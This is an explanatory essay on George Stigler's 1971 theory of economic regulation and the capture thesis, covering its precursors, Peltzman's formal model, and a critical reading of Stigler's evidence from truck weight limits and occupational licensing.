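# George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) and the Chicago capture thesis

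## What did scholars think regulation was for before 1971?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the American economist George J. Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". By regulation he meant the use of state power over particular industries and occupations to decide who may enter them, what they may charge, and which subsidies or protections they receive. Most economists of his day believed instead that governments regulate to protect the public from the failings of markets. The paper became the standard reference for capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates, or another special interest, rather than the public.

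Stigler was born to immigrant parents in Renton, a suburb of Seattle, in 1911 and earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1938 with a thesis on the history of economic thought (Lombardo 2025). He held a chair at Chicago when the paper appeared and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1982, partly for his work on regulation.

### Regulation as a cure for market failure

Stigler attacked public interest theory, the view that regulation exists to correct market failures for the benefit of the public. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace it to the British economist Pigou and describe it as a belief in a benevolent planner. The theory justified regulation mainly by two kinds of market failure. A monopolist can charge more than a competitive market would allow, and a factory can harm third parties, for example with its smoke, without paying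 for the harm.

Public utilities were the model case for regulation. Economists regarded an electricity company as a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply a whole town more cheaply than two firms with two sets of wires. Because an unregulated monopoly would overcharge, the textbook remedy was to hold its price down to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. But at that price the company could not recover the cost of its plant without a subsidy, so in practice commissions aimed at something nearer average cost. Before 1962 nobody had tested whether the commissions succeeded in this, but the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, looking back on the field in Chicago Booth Review (1993), recalled a broad professional consensus that they did.

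In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), the legal scholar Richard Posner reasoned that if regulation answers market failure, it should appear chiefly in industries dominated by a few firms, where the danger of monopoly is greatest, and in industries that impose large costs or confer large benefits on outsiders. He thought that some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Few serious students of the airlines, he wrote, saw anything in the market for air travel that required a government to fix fares and entry, and he said the same of trucking, taxis and stockbroking. In several of these trades, regulators practised entry control, using a legal barrier such as a licence or certificate to keep new competitors out. Entry control is hard to describe as a cure for monopoly, because it lets existing firms earn a rent, the economist's word for income above what a competitive market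 would pay.

Posner was writing three years after Stigler and largely on his side, so his summary of the evidence is not neutral. But his further complaint, that public interest theory had no mechanism, seems right whatever one makes of the evidence. Economists could explain how self-interested buyers and sellers bring about an efficient market, but nobody had explained how a public need turns into a statute. A voter might prefer a policy that benefits 51 percent of the electorate but harms the other 49 percent much more, and the theory gave no reason to expect otherwise.

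Defenders of the public interest theory fell back on the claim that legislatures create agencies for honest public purposes, but the agencies then mismanage the job. Posner found the evidence of mismanagement surprisingly weak. He argued that much of it fits equally well with agencies competently pursuing inefficient goals set by the legislature.

### Capture before Stigler

Before 1971, scholars had already questioned whom regulators served. Stigler remarked that economists had denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) for favouring railroads so often that the charge was a cliché. Much of the early writing on capture concerns the ICC, the US agency that regulated railroads from 1887 and later trucking.

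The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that an agency needs more political support than opposition, or it will lose its powers and its budget (marasmus is a medical term for wasting away). Farmers and commercial shippers, angry at exorbitant and discriminatory rates, had driven the ICC's creation, and for three decades they supported it against the railroads and the courts. After the First World War this support declined. The worst abuses had ended, the farm vote had shrunk as the cities grew, and the railroads had concluded that they could live with the commission. The ICC therefore sought and won the support of railroad management.

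Huntington's evidence includes the president's 1950 proposal to reorganise the ICC and several other commissions on nearly identical lines. Railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, and the Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Huntington wrote that five other commissions succumbed, though he conceded in a footnote that the Senate rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission on the same day. The case of trucking is more telling, because there an industry obtained regulation of a competitor. The ICC acknowledged in 1932 that there was almost no demand to protect shippers from high truck charges. The demand for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates for trucks, not maximum ones. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935 against the wishes of all the principal farm organisations. Most truckers had opposed it too, and their trade association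 supported it only late, after winning assurances about who would enforce it.

Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, turned the story into a general pattern in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He gave commissions a four-phase life cycle of gestation, youth, a maturity in which they lose vitality, and a feeble old age. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) objects that the metaphor is misleading because a body ages on its own, whereas someone has to capture an agency. He would reserve the word "capture" for this kind of conquest and not apply it to laws that a legislature meant to serve an industry from the start. Weingast (1978) counts both as conceptions of capture and calls them "life cycle" and "cartel-by-design".

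The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) and *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that business leaders, including those of the railroads, had wanted federal regulation from the start. In Posner's account of the economic logic, railroads kept forming cartels and then undercutting one another with special rates for favoured customers, so a federal ban on price discrimination would enforce the cartel for them. The Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* describes Kolko's reading as Marxist, with regulation protecting capitalists from consumers and workers. Novak, in *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism*, finds it curious that New Left historians and New Right economists reached the same thesis.

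Huntington and Kolko cannot both be quite right about 1887, and the truth may lie between them. McCraw (1975), in *Regulation in America*, points to Lee Benson's history of railroad politics in New York, in which railroad men support regulation with some reluctance. Posner leaned towards Kolko but granted that other groups had also backed the act. Against Bernstein, he argued that the ICC became stricter with the railroads as it aged, since the Hepburn Act of 1906 gave it the power to fix maximum rates. Under Bernstein's life cycle theory, it should have become more lenient. A defender of Bernstein could answer that the ICC was still in its youth in 1906.

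In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), Theodore Lowi put more of the blame on Congress. He argued that it gave agencies broad, vague powers and left them to bargain with organised interests over how to use them. As a remedy, he proposed a return to basic constitutional principles, which he called "juridical democracy".

Posner complained that none of this amounted to a theory. In his view, it did not explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not stop Congress from creating that agency to control it. Nor did it explain why the regulated firms would capture the agency when their customers had just as obvious an interest in the outcome.

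The legal historian William Novak objects to these writers on different grounds. In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture* (2014), he argues that their insight was old. Earlier generations of Americans did not speak of capture, but they knew that private interests could corrupt republican institutions, and progressive reformers aimed much of their regulation at corporate influence itself. (Posner notes that Woodrow Wilson remarked on the capture of regulators in 1911.) On this reading, which Novak's editors endorse when introducing his chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reformers built the administrative state partly to get around undue influence in legislatures. The objection counts against anyone who supposes that the founders of the regulatory state were naive, and it makes the capture writers look somewhat less original. It does less to undermine claims about regulation's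 results, because a commission designed to keep corporations out can still fail to do so.

### Rational ignorance and the free rider

The capture writers had not explained why a small industry would beat a large public in a democracy. By the 1960s, economists studying politics had developed two ideas that together offer an explanation. Anthony Downs had argued in 1957 that voters show rational ignorance, meaning that they choose not to study an issue because the effort of learning about it outweighs what they would gain. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), stressed the free-rider problem, the temptation to let others pay for a benefit that you will receive anyway.

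Suppose a rule raises the price of a product so that each of 20 million households pays $5 more a year, and ten firms share the resulting $100 million equally. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the purchases households give up at the higher price, which make the public's loss larger than the firms' gain.) A household that spends an evening reading about the rule uses more than $5 worth of time, and its single vote will almost certainly not change anything, so it is sensible for the household to stay ignorant. Each firm, which gains $10 million a year, would be foolish not to know the rule in detail.

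Suppose a campaign for or against the rule costs $4 million. The households could fund the opposition for 20 cents each and would gain $5 each if it succeeded. But a household that doesn't contribute would get the lower price too, so hardly any contribute. The firms are also tempted to let others pay, but less strongly, because there are only ten of them, they can watch one another, and any one of them would still come out $6 million ahead if it paid for the whole campaign alone. If there were instead 10,000 small firms gaining $10,000 each, none could profit by funding the campaign alone, and the industry's position would be much more like the households'.

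Peltzman traces Stigler's argument to Downs and Olson, and it closely matches their work, but Stigler cites them little. His reference list omits Downs, and he instead cites a 1958 article by Gary Becker on voters' poor incentive to learn. He cites Olson in only one footnote, alongside Thomas Moore, for the theory that lobbying organisations overcome free riding by selling their members useful services, and he notes that nobody had tested this theory.

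### Chicago and the price of electricity

Chicago economists brought the habit of testing to the subject. Posner dates the end of the old faith in regulation to 1958, when the *Journal of Law and Economics* began to appear, and Stigler drew on its case studies. Robert Gerwig (1962) found that natural gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 percent more than gas sold within a state, because of the expense and delay of federal review. Peltzman (1965) studied federal officials' power to insure new banks. By Stigler's account, they had used it to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60 percent.

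The most important study was Stigler's own "What Can Regulators Regulate? The Case of Electricity", published with Claire Friedland in 1962. In the early 1920s about a third of American states did not yet regulate electricity rates, so Stigler and Friedland could compare them with the states that did. They ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They explained the price of electricity in each state by urbanisation and income (which affect demand), the price of fuel and the share of cheap hydroelectric power (which affect cost), and whether the state regulated rates. The difference between regulated and unregulated states was under 5 percent and statistically weak, so regulation seemed to have done almost nothing for consumers.

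That result was wrong. Peltzman reran the key regressions on the original data, which Friedland gave him, and found two errors. Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of the usual 1, and had used common logarithms instead of natural ones. A regression coefficient measures the change in price for each unit of the variable, so the first error made the effect look ten times too small, and the second shrank it by a further factor of about 2.3. With both corrected, the estimates imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The errors did not affect statistical significance, because changing a variable's units shrinks an estimate and its margin of error together. The 1962 data are therefore best read as showing a large but imprecisely measured benefit to consumers. In the introduction to their anniversary volume, Lancieri and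 Zingales still describe the original finding as the inspiration for the 1971 paper and do not mention the correction.

By the time Peltzman found the error in the electricity study, the study had already led economists to measure the effects of regulation widely, and their later results did not depend on it. Stigler did not infer capture from the study either. In 1962 he and Friedland thought that regulators could achieve little because customers and capital were free to move elsewhere, and he argued for some years that regulation was mostly ineffective. He gradually abandoned this view as evidence came in that regulation could be very effective, but in the wrong direction. William Jordan's 1972 survey of this first wave of research concluded that regulation appeared to change little in industries that were already monopolies, but typically raised prices, cut output and created rents where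 firms would otherwise have competed, as in transport. The electricity result was part of the evidence for the conclusion about monopolies, so that conclusion is weaker than it looked.

Economists still had to explain why regulation existed if it did not serve the purpose legislatures gave for it, and why it persisted for decades after its failure was plain. Incompetence might explain a bad decade at one agency, but not why the mistakes so regularly favoured producers.

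Economists outside Chicago had also treated politicians as self-interested. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who founded what became the Virginia school of public choice, did so in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), and Peltzman counts their assumption among the ingredients of Stigler's theory. Buchanan and Tullock asked which constitutional rules people would agree to live under, and how large a majority a decision should require, given that agreement is costly to reach and a majority can impose costs on everyone else. Their theory was largely about rules and how to improve them, and Tullock argued in 1967 that the effort people spend seeking political favours is itself a waste. Stigler assumed that political systems are rational instruments for satisfying the desires of a society's members. He, by contrast, took elections and parties as he found them and asked which industries would win,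 a question that can be tested with data on trades such as trucking and barbering.

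## How does an industry acquire regulation, in Stigler's account?

Stigler treats regulation as a product with a demand and a supply, so he explains first what an industry can gain from the state, and then why politicians provide it even though the rest of the public loses.

Stigler began with the power to coerce, the one resource that the state has and even its most powerful citizens lack. A government can take money through taxation and direct the decisions of households and firms without their consent. An industry with political influence can ask the state to use this power in four main ways.

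The most obvious thing an industry can ask the state for is cash. Airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, whether or not they carried mail, and universities and colleges were collecting more than $3 billion a year in federal funds. An industry can also ask the state to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not let in a single new trunk line (a major long-distance carrier) since its creation in 1938. Third, an industry can ask the state to suppress substitutes for its product and encourage complements. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry can ask the state to fix prices. Even an industry with entry control often wants this. Licensed trucking firms, for example, could add trucks under their existing licences and compete their profits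 away unless the state kept rates up.

Some trades have little use for government help other than cash subsidies. Nobody could easily police entry into domestic service, stop commuters from sharing cars instead of taking the bus, or fix the price of used cars, because each one is different.

### Why refiners preferred quotas to cash

Stigler uses oil import quotas as his example. From 1959 the United States limited imports of foreign oil, which was cheaper than American oil, and gave refiners the rights to import the permitted amount. This kept petroleum products expensive at home, while refiners with import rights could buy some of their crude at the lower foreign price. Stigler estimated that the quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year and that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He asked why an industry powerful enough to win the quotas did not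 take the cash instead.

He answered that the existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Rasmusen and Zupan (1991), in *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy*, illustrate this with an invented example. A monopolist makes its product for $2 a unit, sells two units at $6 each and earns a profit of $8. Ten rivals with the same costs are ready to enter. If the government pays every producer a subsidy of $1 a unit, the rivals enter and competition drives the price down to $1. Taxpayers spend $4.50, consumers get the benefit, and the original firm earns nothing. If the government keeps the rivals out instead, the original firm still earns its $8 and the Treasury pays only for enforcement. An industry should therefore prefer cash only when a subsidy would attract little new supply.

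Posner replied that Congress could have limited the cash to oil companies that existed on the day of the grant. The airlines had drawn cash subsidies for years while the Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out. Stigler himself had written that cash loses its appeal unless some "acceptable device" can limit the beneficiaries, but he did not explain why no such device would have been acceptable for oil. He also did not show that the quotas kept new refiners out. His table gives each refinery's quota as a percentage of the oil it processed, and a rule of that kind would not by itself exclude a newcomer.

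A rival explanation is that consumers cannot measure what a quota costs them but could easily see a $2.5 billion payment to oil companies. Stigler mentioned the idea that consumers cannot measure the cost, but set it aside as a "non-rationalist" view. That is odd, because his own account of elections relies on voters knowing little about most policies.

He also dismissed the official justification, national defence, because a tariff would have protected domestic oil supplies too, and the Treasury would have kept the proceeds. Posner, writing after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, thought this showed only that the motives for the quotas were mixed, since it was no longer absurd to want to depend less on foreign oil.

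The evidence on entry is better for trucking. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. Truckers who carried goods between states for hire needed a certificate from the ICC. By his table, 21,044 carriers were operating in 1944 and 16,003 in 1967, a fall of about a quarter, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. (About 7 percent of these were passenger carriers.) Mergers could account for some of the fall, so the applications are better evidence. Between 1962 and 1967 the ICC received almost 30,000 new applications, and the number of operating carriers rose by 119. Some applicants may have been existing carriers who wanted more routes, but it is hard to believe that most were.

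### What the industry gives up

An industry that wins regulation does not get everything a private cartel with the same powers would choose. One of the three limits Stigler named is that small firms gain influence, because politicians pay attention to a firm's political strength as well as its output. Under the original oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Posner doubted this explanation because votes come from employees, and if a firm's workforce is proportional to its sales, small firms have no more votes for their size than large ones. His objection leaves the proportionally larger quotas for small refineries without a good explanation.

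Public procedure is also slow and costly, as Gerwig had found for natural gas. The political process also lets powerful outsiders into the industry's affairs. Smaller communities pressed for television stations of their own, so the government did not allocate channels in the way that would maximise the industry's revenue. Railroads that wanted to abandon unprofitable lines met even more interference.

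### Why politicians supply it

The public loses more from such regulation than the industry gains, and Stigler believed that informed voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct vote. He compared political decisions with purchases to explain why democracies adopt such policies anyway.

A traveller chooses between train and plane alone, on the day of the trip, and people who never travel have no part in the choice. When the public decides whether to subsidise airlines or railroads, everyone must decide at once and live with the result. Voting on every such question would be far too expensive, so voters elect representatives and give them wide discretion. The electorate also includes people with no interest in the matter, and a large shipper has only one vote. Lobbying corrects this somewhat, but voters still have little reason to study particular policies, as Downs had argued. Politicians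 therefore act on the strong preferences of majorities and many strong preferences of minorities, but overlook the weak preferences of both.

If a representative refuses ten large industries the favours they strongly want, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging. He cannot replace their support with that of the people who oppose each favour, because most of them do not care enough for the issue to decide their vote. Stigler observed that nobody could win office on the combined support of those who opposed oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies, hospital subsidies, unnecessary navy shipyards and other such favours.

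The seller in this market is the political party. It must maintain an organisation and provide costly services to voters all year, so an industry that wants regulation must supply it with votes and resources. These resources may include campaign contributions, a businessman's time spent heading a fund-raising committee, or jobs for party workers. Stigler also guessed that legislative leaders receive much of their reward outside politics, and he thought this might explain why so many of them are lawyers. Everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by sending business to his firm, whereas it would have to bribe one who is a physician.

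Although only one party governs at a time, Stigler argued that electoral competition limits its share of the gains from regulation, because a party that demands too much can lose the next election to one that demands less. He borrowed this argument from the economist Harold Demsetz, who had reasoned in 1968 that a natural monopoly need not overcharge if rival firms can compete for the right to serve the market. Where a single party is secure, Stigler expected it to invite requests for protection and demand more in return. Andrei Shleifer, a Harvard economist who contributed to the anniversary volume of Lancieri and colleagues, reverses the roles. He argues that politicians in many countries first impose burdensome rules on new businesses and then collect bribes for relief from them. His account still centres on exchange between politicians and firms, but the firms did not ask for the regulation.

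Stigler's summary of his thesis, that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, is stronger than his argument. He wrote that the pressure on representatives "does not mean that every large industry can get what it wants". He was less cautious about the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought economists who criticised it for favouring the railroads might as well criticise the Great Atlantic and Pacific Tea Company, a grocery chain, for selling groceries. In his view, preaching to the commissioners would achieve nothing, and reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers.

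### The missing step between Congress and the agency

Stigler's grocery comparison does not account for the difference between parties and commissioners. In his theory, parties sell regulation because they need votes and money, but ICC commissioners did not run for office. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, object that he made little effort to distinguish legislators from bureaucrats, who work under different institutions and have different incentives. Without that distinction, they argue, he could not fully explain how a business-friendly regime emerges, or why it sometimes fails to.

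One could fill the gap by assuming that Congress controls the agencies. Posner noted that an agency must ask the appropriations committees for money every year, so it has good reason to please them. But he also argued that a legislature supervises its agencies less closely as its own workload grows. If so, an industry that has won over Congress may still have to win over the agency. Carrigan and Coglianese think the objection limits how far Stigler's claims generalise but does not refute them. They note that economists such as Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later modelled legislators and agencies separately.

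### Could any evidence count against it?

Posner admired the theory but thought it "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". His main complaint was that it does not specify the size at which adding members begins to hurt a group's chances of winning regulation more than it helps. A small group is easier to organise, but a large group has more votes. A large group also needs the state's help more, because thousands of firms cannot fix prices privately as a few often can.

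Even the free-rider problem does not establish the size at which an industry becomes too large to organise. Posner imagined an industry of ten firms that each contribute $1,000 to a campaign, for a total of $10,000. An industry of 10,000 firms might never persuade its members to give $1,000 each, but it can match that total by raising $1 from each. A firm can shirk a $1 contribution too, and collecting it may cost more than $1. These are fair objections to the example, but they do not establish a size limit either.

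The car industry illustrates this problem. It had few firms, so it should have been easy to organise, and it had a huge workforce that could supply votes. Posner had once thought the theory clearly predicted that such an industry would obtain favourable regulation. Yet the carmakers seemed to have won little, and they had failed to stop new rules on safety and emissions. A defender of the theory could reply that so few firms can collude without the government's help and so had little demand for regulation. The theory could also accommodate the regulation of farming, which had many producers, and of local telephone service, which had one. Posner concluded that the theory was at best a list of relevant criteria. Stigler had already conceded part of this, writing that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour and could offer only "plausible conjectures".

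### Peltzman's model

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) put Stigler's argument into mathematics and found that some of it did not follow. Stigler held that the cost of organising keeps the winning group small. In Peltzman's version, a rise in that cost has two opposite effects on the group's size. It encourages the politician to concentrate the benefits on fewer people, but it also leaves the group with less money to quiet its opponents, which favours a larger group because fewer people are then left to oppose it.

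Peltzman's more important change was to drop the assumption that regulation has a single winner. He described Stigler's political market as an auction in which the highest bidder receives the right to tax everyone else, a description that fits the history of the ICC poorly. In *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, Peltzman (1981) asks why a captured commission would have made the railroads keep excess capacity, which amounted to a huge tax on their owners for the benefit of a few shippers. In his 1976 model, politicians routinely make such concessions. He reported that Stigler had reached the same conclusion at the same time.

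In the model a politician sets the price *p* that an industry may charge. The politician's support, *M*, falls as the price rises, because consumers object, and it rises with the industry's profit, *π*. The two are linked, because demand and production costs, *c*, determine how much profit each price yields. The politician's problem is to

maximise *M*(*p*, *π*) subject to *π* = *f*(*p*, *c*),

and at the best price

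∂*M*/∂*π* = −(∂*M*/∂*p*) / (∂*f*/∂*p*).

The left side is the support the politician gains from one more dollar of industry profit. The right side is the support the politician gains from consumers by cutting the price just enough to cost the industry one dollar of profit. If the two were unequal, the politician could gain support by changing the price.

Rasmusen and Zupan's invented market, where the competitive price is $2 and the monopoly price $6, can serve as an illustration. Suppose that each dollar of profit wins the politician one vote, and that each dollar on the price above $2 loses one, three or four votes among consumers. (Peltzman assumed diminishing returns on both sides, which these constant rates leave out.)

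| Price | Profit | Net votes if each $1 on the price loses 1 | Net votes if it loses 3 | Net votes if it loses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $8.00 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| $5 | $7.50 | **4.5** | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| $4 | $6.00 | 4.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| $3 | $3.50 | 2.5 | **0.5** | −0.5 |
| $2 | $0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.0** |

The politician never chooses the monopoly price if consumers put up any resistance. Near that price, a small cut barely reduces the industry's profits but still pleases consumers. So even an industry that dominates its regulator gets less than it would from a perfectly run private cartel.

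The argument is weaker at the competitive price, where the politician leaves the price in the last column. Consumers buy four units there, so a $1 rise costs them about $4. It also loses the politician four votes, so consumers' dollars count about as much as producers' dollars. The price settles between the two extremes only if consumers' losses carry less political weight than producers' gains, and that still depends on Stigler's uninformed voters. Peltzman acknowledged that his analysis did not establish whether the price would differ more than trivially from either extreme. He set aside the question of who gets how much, which is close to the question Posner had found unanswered. He also treated the regulator as if voters elected it directly, so his revision still leaves out the step between Congress and the agency.

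The model predicts that politicians will find regulation most attractive in natural monopolies and highly competitive trades, where the price starts at one extreme and moving it gains the most support. This would explain why governments regulated both telephones and farming, which Posner had found puzzling. Peltzman admitted, however, that it did not explain why they left so many competitive shops and manufacturers unregulated. The model also predicts that regulators will favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms, because they spread losses and gains across both groups.

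Peltzman used 1968 air fares to test a further prediction, that regulators spread one group's cost advantage among all customers. Long flights cost less per mile than short ones, so his political model predicted that the Civil Aeronautics Board would set fares further above cost as distance increased. A profit-seeking cartel would do the same on shorter routes, where planes compete with cars and trains, but its margins should level off beyond about 600 miles, where that competition disappears. Actual margins kept rising at the same rate beyond 600 miles, as Peltzman's model predicted. By 1974, however, the board had moved to fares based on cost and the pattern had vanished. Peltzman wrote that he would not pretend his model offered any insight into the change.

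## What do the trucking and licensing data show?

Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks and state licensing of occupations. Both tests use regression, as did his electricity study with Friedland. In a regression, a coefficient is the estimated effect of a one-unit increase in a factor. The t-value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. By convention, a t-value of about 2 or more (ignoring the sign) means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an estimate. R² ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in the outcome that all the factors together account for.

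### Truck weight limits

Before 1925 trucks worked almost entirely within cities. By 1930 better vehicles and roads had given them about 4 percent of intercity freight, and the railroads were fighting back, partly through state regulation. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Stigler noted that the weight limits applied even to trucks exempt from licensing.

He expected three things to affect a state's limit. Farmers who owned trucks would want the state to allow heavy ones. Railroads would resist heavy trucks most where rail hauls were short, because trucks competed well on short trips and poorly on long ones. The public would worry about damage to the roads, but less so where the roads were good. His measures were the number of farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers, the average distance in miles that railroads carried freight, and the percentage of roads with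 a high-quality surface. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states in 1932–33, he estimated that

limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads,

with the limit in thousands of pounds and an R² of 0.502. An extra 100 miles on the average rail haul therefore goes with an extra 2,870 pounds on the limit. The equation works out as follows for New York and Kentucky.

| | New York | Pounds | Kentucky | Pounds |
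|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 12,280 | | 12,280 |
| Farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | 220.5 | 7,409 | 20.05 | 674 |
| Average rail haul (miles) | 163.3 | 4,687 | 227.5 | 6,529 |
| Good roads (percent) | 21.5 | 5,678 | 1.81 | 478 |
| **Predicted limit** | | **30,054** | | **19,961** |
| Actual limit | | 33,600 | | 18,000 |

The equation correctly predicts a higher limit in New York than in Kentucky but underestimates the gap. All of the predicted gap comes from farm trucks and roads. Kentucky's railroads carried freight farther than New York's, so the railroad variable alone would predict a higher limit in Kentucky.

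Stigler ran the same regression for six-wheel trucks in 46 states. The coefficient on rail haul is nearly three times as large as in the four-wheel equation (0.0788, with a t-value of 2.97), which makes sense if railroads feared the biggest trucks most. But the R² is only 0.243. Stigler wrote that all three variables are statistically significant, but that is true only of the four-wheel equation, because road quality has a t-value of 1.15 in the six-wheel one.

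### Who gained from the limits?

These results are odd evidence for the thesis that an industry acquires its own regulation, because the weight limits hurt trucking, the regulated industry. Railroads gained, since they wanted to suppress a substitute for their own service, and so to some extent did farmers, who were allowed heavier trucks where they used more trucks. The results do fit Stigler's broader theory, in which an industry can also use the state against its rivals. But he also included road quality in the equation to represent a concern of the general public. If it does represent that concern, legislatures were weighing the public's interest alongside those of the railroads and farmers.

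The farm variable is also an awkward measure of political power. Stigler divided the number of farm trucks by the number of farm workers, not by the state's whole population, so it measures how much farmers relied on trucks, not how many votes they had. New Jersey scores 230 and Mississippi 30, though farmers surely mattered more to politicians in Mississippi. The variable may partly reflect prosperity. Stigler conceded that the other two measures had weaknesses too. He had assumed that each railroad's average haul was the same in every state it served, and he noted that good roads might be a result of heavy truck use.

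The most direct evidence of railroad influence is a rule in Texas and Louisiana. Both states set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler called the railroads' part in such rules "incontrovertible". A legislature worried about road damage would more naturally have written the rule in terms of distance or axle weight, though trucks serving a single station arguably drove fewer miles and did less damage.

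The regression does not capture this influence well, because the length of rail hauls can show how much railroads had to fear from trucks but not how much political power they had in the state. Louisiana's average rail haul was 201 miles, close to the average for all states, and the equation predicts a limit of about 19,600 pounds for its four-wheel trucks. The actual limit in Stigler's table is 13,400 pounds.

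Carrigan and Coglianese describe a rival explanation, based on population density, from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and an editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Where people live far apart, railroads must carry goods farther, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Sparse population could cause both long rail hauls and high weight limits, even if railroads did no lobbying.

Stigler's state figures give this explanation mixed support. Only five states allowed four-wheel trucks of 30,000 pounds or more, and four of them (New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Jersey) were among the most densely populated in the country. Density could still matter among states with similar roads and similar numbers of farm trucks, and it looks more plausible for six-wheel trucks, where North Dakota had the highest limit. But the figures don't clearly support the railroad explanation either.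 The length of the rail haul alone has almost no correlation with the four-wheel limit. The effect appears only when the regression controls for farm trucks and roads, so it depends on those being the right controls, and density is an obvious omission.

### When states licensed eleven occupations

Licensing is more central to the thesis because the regulated group can itself gain. Practising without a licence is a crime, so licensing effectively controls entry to an occupation. Stigler expected an occupation to win licensing sooner if it had many members, who could supply votes, and if they were concentrated in large cities, where it would be easier to organise them and deal with free riders. He expected licensing to come later if the occupation's customers were organised well enough to resist.

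For each of eleven occupations, Stigler tried to explain when each state first regulated entry. His two variables were the occupation's share of the state's labour force and the fraction of its members who worked in cities of more than 100,000 people (50,000 for the earliest data). Both coefficients should be negative, because a larger or more urban occupation should be licensed earlier. For barbers the urban coefficient is −26.1, so a state with 10 percentage points more of its barbers in large cities licensed them about 2.6 years earlier.

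The eleven regressions yield 22 coefficients. Stigler counted nine as statistically significant, all with the expected sign. Only seven have a t-value of 2 or more, so he seems to have included two slightly weaker ones. Of all 22, 17 have the expected negative sign, compared with about 11 expected by chance. But the R² ranges from 0.007 for embalmers to 0.329 for veterinarians, so the regressions leave most of the variation in timing unexplained. Stigler wrote that the results "are not robust" and partly blamed crude data. For example, he used 1930 data on barbers, although 14 states were licensing them by 1910.

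When Stigler pooled the occupations, urban concentration had a t-value of 4.00, while occupation size had a t-value of only 0.59. This fits the part of his theory about the cost of organising, but not the part about votes. He did observe, in a comparison of only eleven occupations, that the larger ones generally won licensing earlier than the smaller ones. The exceptions were barbers, a large occupation that was licensed late, and embalmers, a small one that was licensed early.

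Stigler then compared ten licensed professions with seven unlicensed ones, using 1960 figures. The licensed professions earned $8,741 a year on average, against $5,768 for the unlicensed ones. Their members were also much less likely to work for an employer, and he argued that businesses have an incentive to oppose licensing the people they hire. Professions with a national market, such as college teaching and engineering, were unlicensed or only partly licensed. He had predicted this too, because employers could recruit elsewhere if one state's practitioners pushed up their pay.

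The income comparison is weak evidence. Stigler meant it to show that prosperous occupations have more to gain from licensing. But if licensing raises incomes, as he also argued, licensed workers would earn more in 1960 whatever they had earned before. He responded that "one may assume" their incomes had also been higher before licensing. Neither size nor urban concentration distinguished licensed from unlicensed professions, although urban concentration had been his best predictor of the timing of licensing. He claimed only "a modicum" of additional support for his theory.

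The timing results also fit a public interest explanation. Customers often cannot judge the skill of a doctor or a dentist, and a licence can protect them from incompetent ones. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that if licensing serves this purpose, it should come first where it does the most good, in cities and in states where many people supply and use the service, which is the same pattern Stigler predicted from lobbying.

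His evidence on veterinarians is more useful because the two explanations conflict there. If licensing served the public interest, states with many livestock relative to their rural population should have licensed veterinarians early, since they would have needed competent ones most. Stigler reported that these states licensed them later, and livestock farmers were the one well-defined set of customers in his sample. This is the best evidence in his licensing study, but he gave it one sentence and no figures.

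### Later research on why licensing spread

Economists have since tested the two explanations against each other. Law and Kim (2005), in *Specialization and Regulation*, also studied eleven occupations, and examined how medical licensing affected deaths, malpractice and doctors' earnings. They concluded that the evidence fits the protection of poorly informed customers better than capture, at least for the Progressive Era of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. As knowledge became more specialised, customers found it harder to judge the quality of professional work.

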